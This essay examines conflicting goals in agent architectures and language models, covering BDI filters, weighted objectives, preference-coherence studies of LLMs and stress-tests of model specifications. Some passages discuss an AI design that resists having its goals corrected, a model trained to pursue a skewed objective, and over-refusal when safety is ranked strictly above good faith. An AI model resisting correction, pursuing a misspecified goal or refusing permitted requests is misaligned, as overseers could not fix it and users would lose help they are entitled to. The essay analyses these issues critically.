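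These mechanisms are useful only when deliberation takes a lot of time or computation. Cariani quotes Pollack and Ringuette's remark that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is very simple. He doubts it always will be, since some planning is open-ended, such as deciding when to change the subject of a conversation. But the remark fits Bratman's early argument, which applies only to agents with limited time to think.

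### Which goals conflict

The filter also has to recognise incompatible plans, but many agent programs do not check for them. Khan and Lespérance write in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language (Extended Version)* that, to save time, common BDI programming languages ignore an agent's other intentions when selecting a plan, so the agent can end up with inconsistent plans. Winikoff, in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, calls agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about how goals affect one another.

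Checking whether goals are compatible causes problems of its own. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) compares an "over-optimistic" strategy, which adopts goals without checking their compatibility, with a strategy that adopts a goal only if it is compatible with every current intention. Under the second strategy, an agent can get stuck. Suppose the delivery robot's only intention is to tidy a storeroom, and its strongest desire is now to recharge. It cannot adopt the goal of recharging because that is incompatible with tidying, and it cannot drop the intention to tidy because the program never removes the last intention. The designers had to add another procedure to release the agent.

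Programmers can also let goals conflict and require consistency only later. In the logic of *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, an agent may have the goal of being in the laboratory and the goal of being on the ward without having the goal of being in both at once. These goals do not have to agglomerate, and in this respect they resemble Ruth's desires more than her intentions.

Researchers who do check for conflict disagree about how to define it. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) reviews several definitions.

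**Conflicting actions.** For Hulstijn and van der Torre, two goals conflict if achieving them requires conflicting actions. This definition depends on what counts as a conflict between actions. Shams and colleagues describe an earthquake response team that has to evacuate an area and build a shelter there. The team cannot do both at once, because people must leave before building starts. If actions conflicted whenever they could not overlap, these two goals would wrongly count as conflicting, even though evacuating first makes building possible.

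Rahwan and Amgoud count two desires as conflicting if the beliefs that support achieving them contradict each other. One of the robot's plans might depend on the bridge between two buildings being open, and another on it being closed for cleaning. This definition leaves out conflicts caused by scarce resources. The robot may have consistent beliefs about how to reach two wards but only enough charge to reach one.

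Thangarajah and colleagues treat shortages of time, money or other resources as a source of conflict between goals. This covers goals that compete for limited battery power, but not goals that are incompatible regardless of resources, such as keeping a door open and keeping it shut.

**No common plan.** Others say that two goals conflict if no plan can achieve both. This definition covers the door case, and also the battery case if plans account for charge. But it can be slow to check because the agent may have to search many plans.

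Some goals conflict only in certain circumstances. *ACoRe* (2023), a paper on software specification, calls a set of goals divergent if some "boundary condition" makes it impossible to satisfy them all, but dropping any one of them would make the rest consistent. The condition cannot simply be that the goals fail. Suppose the robot must set off at once whenever it gets an urgent parcel, and must go straight to its charger whenever its battery is low. It can follow both rules for months until an urgent parcel arrives when the battery is low. If designers find such a case in advance, they can still reword, remove or add goals. However, the definition does not distinguish conflicts that arise daily from those that arise once in ten years.

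These definitions depend only on whether an agent can satisfy all of its goals, so they miss partial competition. If the robot makes a detour to collect a second parcel, it may still deliver the first on time, but the detour makes this less likely. Practical consistency can cover such cases under its probability rule, but that rule is too strict about ordinary plans.

### Priorities, weights, limits and minimum levels

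Once an agent has found a conflict, it needs a rule for settling it, and the simplest is a fixed order of priority. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) describes an agent that has finished work and could return home or recharge its battery, but not both at once. A rule ranks "operational" goals, such as recharging, as more urgent than "required" goals, such as going home, so the agent recharges. If it then gets a second operational goal, to replace a part, the rule can't settle the conflict because neither operational goal outranks the other. Under the stricter of two ways of handling incompatible goals, the agent then makes no decision.

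A designer must also decide what happens when the agent cannot act on its most important goal. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) has agents set such a goal aside and work on less important ones, though it notes that they could instead drop the goal or wait blindly for a chance to pursue it. A strict order of goals also has a more serious fault, because if a fuller battery always matters more than a delivery, the robot will not leave its charger at 99 per cent.

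Weights avoid this by letting a large gain for one goal make up for a small loss to another. Shams and colleagues give each goal a value and each broken rule a penalty. The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility, which is the total value of the goals the plan achieves minus the penalties for the rules it breaks. In their earthquake example, running a hospital is worth 25 points and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. If the agent detects poison in the water, it must stop distributing water or lose 10 points.

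Suppose the hospital cannot run without that water. An agent that stopped the supply and only organised the camp would score 18. One that kept distributing the water and achieved both goals would score 25 + 18 − 10 = 33. An agent that maximises its score would therefore hand out poisoned water, because the designer set the penalty lower than the value of the hospital. The designer could raise the penalty above 25, but that might not be enough with more goals at stake.

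If the rule is instead a hard constraint, no score can justify breaking it, and the agent chooses the camp. Shams and colleagues mostly favour penalties, because an agent may do better to break a minor rule to reach an important goal or obey a more important rule. Hard constraints can also clash and leave the agent with no permissible plan. They suit a few rules that an agent should never break, provided designers check in advance that it can always obey them all.

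A designer could also set a minimum level for each goal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, describe Herbert Simon's view that people with limited time and knowledge "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that reaches a chosen level of aspiration. For the robot, the levels might be that its battery must stay above 20 per cent and nine parcels in ten must arrive on time. It can then leave its charger at 99 per cent. It still needs another rule for days when it cannot reach every level, and perhaps one for choosing among several plans that reach them all.

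Weights and minimum levels differ in more than convenience. Suppose the hospital has an east building and a west building, and the robot can follow one of three policies each day. A policy's score for each building is the share of that building's parcels that arrive on time.

| Policy | East building | West building |
|---|---|---|
| Serve only the east | 1 | 0 |
| Serve both | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Serve only the west | 0 | 1 |

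Serving both buildings scores badly because the robot loses time crossing between them. If the east building has weight w and the west has weight 1 − w, then serving only the east scores w, serving both scores 0.4, and serving only the west scores 1 − w. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, one of them is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights will make the robot serve both buildings. A rule that each building must get at least 0.3 every day will.

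The robot could also toss a coin each morning to decide which building to serve. Over time each building would average 0.5, which is better than 0.4. But on any day one building would get all its parcels and the other none, which might be acceptable for office supplies but would be terrible for medicines.

The same choice arises in multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a separate reward for each goal. Researchers can average each goal's reward over many runs and score the averages, or score each run and average the scores. Suppose the score is the reward of whichever building does worse. The coin toss scores 0.5 by the first method, and serving both buildings scores 0.4. By the second method, the coin toss scores 0 because one building or the other gets nothing each day, while serving both still scores 0.4.

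Judging each run separately may also require the software to keep track of what it has achieved so far. If the robot has delivered most of the east building's parcels by midday, it has more reason to spend the afternoon at the west building. Some of these systems learn a range of policies, each making a different trade-off, so that a person can compare the options before choosing one. Designers then don't have to guess the right weights beforehand.

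### Would conflicting goals make an agent safer?

So far conflict has been something for designers to manage. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, argues that they should build it in. Muraven, a psychologist who studies self-control, proposes giving an artificial agent many independent goals modelled on human motives, all competing to control what it does. The agent selects one goal and suppresses the others, but not for good. It switches when

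1. it has achieved the goal, or at least an intermediate step towards it,
2. something blocks its progress,
3. something around it signals a chance to pursue another important goal, or
4. it tires of suppressing the other goals, which becomes more likely the longer and harder it has suppressed them.

He expects two main benefits. Such an agent would not become obsessed, because other goals would interrupt even a task that was going well. If designers described one goal badly, it would do less damage because it would be only one of many. He offers no experiment to support either claim, but argues that humans already work this way.

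The argument about obsession is plausible. If the delivery robot's only goal were to clear corridors, it might spend all night moving the same chairs. A need to recharge or deliver parcels would interrupt it. But ordinary minimum levels could also stop it from obsessing. Once the corridors were clear enough, the robot would turn to something else, without needing to tire of the task.

The argument about badly described goals works best for harm that builds up gradually. If a bad goal controls the robot for a tenth of the time, it may do roughly a tenth of the damage. But a robot that counts a patient's oxygen cylinder as clutter can do serious harm by clearing it away once. Having more goals also gives designers more chances to make a mistake. If each of ten goals independently had a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious error, the chance of at least one error would be about 40 per cent.

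Muraven admits that an agent like this would be easily distracted, prone to giving up and less efficient. He also says it could waste effort by undoing its own work. Suppose the robot sets off for the fifth floor, and its battery runs down until recharging becomes its strongest goal. It returns to the basement and charges for a minute, but then delivering the parcel becomes its strongest goal again, so it appears to be balancing the two goals while achieving neither.

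He answers that the agent needs control processes that select one goal and hold back the others. But intentions do much of this in Bratman's architecture. The robot could form an intention to charge until the battery is half full and filter out deliveries in the meantime. Conflicting goals may therefore be useful in an agent, but only if something keeps it from acting on all of them at once.

Muraven lists high resistance to change, from outside or within, as another of the agent's strengths, but it looks more like a danger. He expects that changing or removing a goal after training would probably cause the whole system to fail, because the agent's behaviour develops from the interaction of all its goals during training. This would help protect the agent from someone who tried to corrupt it, but it would also prevent its designers from correcting the badly described goal that his proposal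 was supposed to make tolerable. In a system with explicit priorities, they could at least find the faulty rule and change it.

He also thinks the agent would be aligned with people because it would start with human goals. But the human motives he lists include dominance, gaining control and increasing one's resources, which most safety researchers would be very reluctant to give a powerful machine. A person's other motives and other people usually keep these in check, but people might not be able to restrain a machine much more capable than they are.

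He allows for some "sacrosanct" goals that override all others, but warns against training them too strongly, because an agent that could never hurt a human might be unable to give an injection. This is a familiar problem with hard constraints, so his proposal still requires wording a few rules very carefully.

The evidence for fatigue is weak as well. The proposal draws on research suggesting that people who exert self-control on one task have less of it for the next. In 2016, psychologists at 23 laboratories tested this on more than 2,000 people, and in 2021 another group tested it at 36 laboratories on more than 3,000. Both projects found an average effect close to zero. Longer or harder tasks might still reduce self-control, but these results undermine the claim that such fatigue is a proven part of human self-regulation.

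Engineers could still give a machine a timer that imitates fatigue, whether or not people work that way. But in Muraven's account, fatigue weakens the suppression of every competing goal. If one of those goals is harmful, the agent becomes more likely to act on it the longer it has suppressed it. A designer could exempt harmful goals, but would first have to identify them.

Muraven suggests testing simplified versions of these agents on well-known dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley only by causing another person's death. Researchers would learn little about obsession or accumulating errors from a single choice of that kind. A more useful experiment would give the same badly described goal to two simulated robots, one with independent goals and fatigue and the other with a filter and a minimum level for each goal. Researchers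 would run both for a long time and compare the worst thing each did.

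## Conflicting objectives in language models

The hospital's delivery robot stores its intentions separately from its beliefs and desires, so a programmer can check whether two of them conflict. A language model has no such store. It produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next, and researchers mostly have to infer its objectives from what it writes and does. It may not even have the kind of attitudes that coherence requirements govern.

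### Do coherence requirements apply to language models?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. A toaster is arational, because norms of rationality do not apply to it at all. Their argument about which description fits language models concerns belief:

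1. A belief is defective if it is false. Other states are not: someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if she isn't one.
2. Developers first train a model to predict text. After this training alone, the model's internal states do their job if they help it predict text, whether or not they are true.
3. So a model with only this training has no beliefs, even if it represents the world in detail.
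4. Developers usually train the model further, for example by having people rate its answers. If the ratings reward truthfulness, its internal states acquire the job of being true, and can then be beliefs.
5. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model with beliefs ought to have consistent ones.

The fourth step is the weakest because people who rate answers reward the ones they believe, which may be false. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the old question of whether perception connects people to the world or only to how it appears.

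A model tuned for truthfulness is still trained to predict text, and its training text is full of contradictions. If it contradicts itself, it may be irrational, or it may be imitating that text well. Hofweber and colleagues describe a companion experiment that controlled how incoherent the training text was and found that the model's probabilities tracked that incoherence. They take this largely as a sign that rational norms have some effect on models, but a model that only imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

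The argument extends to degrees of belief. Hofweber and colleagues propose measuring a model's degree of belief by asking it whether something is so, then dividing the probability that it agrees by the probability that it either agrees or disagrees. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Suppose a model believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and also to degree 0.6 that it won't. Whether or not it rains, the squared distances from the truth add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Believing each to degree 0.5 would give 0.50 in either case, so a model that aims at truth would do better with those degrees of belief.

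Hofweber and colleagues leave intention for later work. For their argument to cover intention, a model would need states that do what intentions do. Suppose Ruth asks a model to arrange her Saturday. It writes "train to the sea" in its plan, books the ticket, looks for lunch on the coast, and drops a mountain hut from its list because she could not get to both. The plan settles where to go and rules out other options, much as Ruth's own intention would, whereas a one-off answer to "Which would you prefer?" does neither.

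These states would also need a standard that conflicting intentions violate. One candidate is Brunero's suggestion that intention aims at controlled action. If developers reward a model for carrying out its plans, those plans might acquire that aim, just as its other states might acquire the aim of truth. Two incompatible plans could not both achieve this aim. But it can be worth having both even though one is certain to fail, as in the Video Game, so the argument is weaker for intention than for belief. Bratman's practical argument may be stronger, at least for a model that has limited computation for a long task and makes bookings that Ruth's friend relies on.

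### One ranking or several

Experiments on language models have mostly measured preferences rather than intentions. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, so that a single utility function can represent them. The agents that Thornley wants to build would be incoherent by this definition because their preferences have gaps.

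Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders, and in most experiments asked each question ten times. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible by the formula

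P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages of 1 and 0 and variances of a half each, the model should choose the first about 84 per cent of the time.

This fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were made by coin toss. The utilities also partly matched the models' free-form answers. When asked, for instance, which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

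The evidence for completeness is weaker. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as expressing indifference. But GPT-4o's choices after such large changes in the amount do not rule out a gap like Ruth's between her two homes. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, it would have a gap rather than a tie. Averaging the answers from the two orders gives an even split in both cases, so the method cannot distinguish a gap from a tie.

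Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, say that a model's stated values should not change when only the form of the question changes. They put 180 opinion questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the results by more than the typical difference between countries in surveys of people. In another test, the models compared cover letters written in contrasting cultural styles. Asking the models to give reasons before their ratings significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural dimensions.

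Khan and colleagues also re-examined the most striking claim in *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that answer for every pair. (They averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so this is not an exact repetition.)

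Neither format obviously reveals what GPT-4o really prefers. "No preference" could reflect indifference, or it could be what training has taught the model to say about the worth of human lives. A forced choice could uncover a slight preference or create one. The five-point ranking is coherent by Mazeika and colleagues' definition, since an eleven-way tie is complete and transitive, but it disagrees with the forced-choice ranking. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's rankings stayed much the same in other languages, with typing errors and with different labels for the options, but all of these checks used a choice between two options.

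When researchers force more recent models to choose, the models' choices still fit a single ranking well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four areas: religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices held back from the fitting, and never less than 88.9 per cent in any area.

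The few choices that do not fit may still follow a pattern. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) suggests that some models behave like a group of voters. Suppose a model answers from each of three rankings a third of the time: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. Its overall preferences are circular, though each ranking is coherent.

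Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four tasks. The models judged which of two people a runaway car should kill, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. If a model's choices come from a single ranking with equal noise on every item, and it usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than chance would explain. They also broke it when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed.

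This does not by itself refute the method in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and A has a standard deviation of 3 while B and C have one of 0.5. The method's formula then predicts that B is chosen over C 92 per cent of the time and A over C only 74 per cent, although the averages give a single ranking with A at the top. Full cycles are stronger evidence against the method, since the formula rules them out apart from sampling error. In one such cycle, the model gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

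Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings produced each model's answers. Their measure equals 1 if one ranking produces all the answers, and is higher when several rankings each produce some of them.

| Rater | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Humans | 2.57 | – | – |

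A language model can have several rankings of the same items without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the cities in two of its rankings and 41st in the main one, which looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues accept this explanation for factual questions. They also note that their model cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related items together. Their model predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did mainly for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and it made little or no difference for jokes and populations.

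Having a single ranking is not always an advantage. On the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B protected children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. These choices broadly matched the largest group of human answers, but about a quarter of the human answers reflected a ranking that tended to favor executives and criminals over children and pregnant women.

All these studies combine answers from separate runs of a model, which limits what they show about coherence in the philosophers' sense. If Ruth preferred the mountains on Monday and the sea on Tuesday, she might only have changed her mind. A model would violate something like intention consistency if, in a single run, it planned both trips for Ruth while representing that she could not take both. Pooled choices between A and B cannot show whether models do this.

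Even so, unstable answers can cause trouble for people who rely on them. Some software asks a model how much a person would pay for a flight or a flat, then infers the person's utility function from the answers and acts on it. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. These were judgements about someone else's preferences, so they aren't evidence of what the models themselves prefer. But if Ruth let such a program choose her flat, its estimate of how she weighs the sea against being near her father might depend on which questions it asked the model.

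### Steady errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "incoherent" in another sense. They ask whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time, and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction. With invented figures:

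| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Larger | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

The larger model is better in both respects, and its answers scatter less, but its error-incoherence is higher because its bias has fallen further.

Error-incoherence has little to do with whether a model's attitudes fit together. A model that booked Ruth into both the mountains and the sea every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, even though its plan would be a standard example of inconsistency.

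Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually taking at least 30 answers to each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. This might be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

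Longer reasoning does not necessarily make a model's answers less consistent. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model that reasons for longer than usual has already gone wrong.

Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models showed less error-incoherence on easy questions and more on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

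Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a bad goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks where developers reward the right thing. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people wanted. They think the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate where developers specify the objective badly. The share of errors that serve a bad goal also doesn't measure harm, since one such error in a hundred may matter more than the other 99.

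### When written rules clash

Some conflicts come from the instructions. Developers write model specifications, documents that set out how a model should behave and that help to shape its training. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases where such rules pull in different directions:

1. They drew random pairs of values from a list of 3,307 and had models write requests that set the two against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats.
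2. They collected answers from 12 models made by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.
3. They scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6, and used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement.
4. They had three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification that OpenAI had published.

More than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios produced substantial disagreement among most of the models. Disagreement was a useful sign of problems in the rules. A majority of the judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they disagreed least.

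One such scenario involves a request for information that has legitimate research uses but might also be dangerous. Refusing breaches the principle "assume best intentions", and answering breaches the restrictions on harmful content. These rules are consistent by Marcus's definition, because both can be followed in a possible world where nobody asks for dangerous information, but a model that receives such a request still has to respond. Its position is like Ruth's when the hospital moved her father's operation to the day of the wedding, and the conflict is not evidence that the model's attitudes are incoherent.

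Five failures do not prove that a sixth answer would also fail. A model might explain the general principles and leave out the dangerous details, or ask what the information is for. Zhang and colleagues reply that the rules are more likely to be at fault when five quite different answers all fail than when five similar ones do. Their method is therefore a good way to find rules worth rereading, but someone still has to check whether those rules are at fault.

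A developer can settle some clashes by ranking instructions by who gives them. For example, the developer's rules might outrank those of a business that uses the model, and the business's rules might outrank a user's requests. Then if a hospital tells the model to discuss only appointments, the model should not advise a visitor on medicines. But this ranking cannot settle the case of the dangerous information, because both principles come from the developer. The developer could rank safety strictly above good faith, but then, like the robot that never leaves its charger, the model would refuse at the slightest hint of danger.

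The alternative is to describe what matters and let the model decide. This suits unforeseen cases, but it makes it harder to check whether the model obeyed. The three judges in the experiment had the whole specification, yet any two agreed on only 68 to 77 per cent of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The judge o3 found nothing false in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 ruled that omitting two well-established theories breached the requirement for factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, so the specification needs to define whether an omission can count as inaccurate.

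Even rules that do not conflict can be too loose to guide a choice. All five OpenAI models refused when asked how to build a weapon for self-defence from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect himself. The judges passed every answer, although some were plainly more useful to a frightened person than others.

### Three faults that can look alike

Suppose the hospital uses a language model to decide which parcel its robot should carry first, and on Tuesday the robot delivers stationery while an urgent medicine waits. This could happen for at least three reasons.

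- The model has no stable ranking. Given the same two parcels again, it might send the medicine first.
- Its instructions conflict. One rule tells it to send urgent medicines at once, another tells it never to interrupt a round, and the medicine arrived in the middle of a round.
- It reliably pursues the wrong objective. During training, surgeons rated its decisions, so it learned to put their parcels first, and the stationery was for a surgeon.

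Running the same case many times distinguishes the first fault from the third. The first model's answers vary between runs, so its error-incoherence is high. The third model's error-incoherence is 0, and a single utility function would fit its choices very well. By the standard of *Utility Engineering*, it is the most coherent of the three.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not show whether its rules conflict, because a model with conflicting rules may obey one of them every time or alternate between them, depending on its training. Comparing its answers with the rules is more informative. Looking only for disagreement among models can miss a conflict, since they may all break the same rule. All five OpenAI models, for example, refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach of the specification's principle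 that models should present views from anywhere on a spectrum of opinion, and they see a tension between that principle and the demand for accuracy.

The remedies differ too. When the model's answers are scattered, the hospital can ask it several times and combine the results. When Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, so averaging four left about a quarter of it. The hospital can do this before the robot sets off, but not after it has delivered the wrong parcel. If the rules conflict, someone has to decide whether an urgent medicine may interrupt a round and write the decision down. Averaging doesn't help with the model that favours surgeons, because every answer contains the same mistake. Its developers have to change what they reward, perhaps by having the wards rate its decisions as well.
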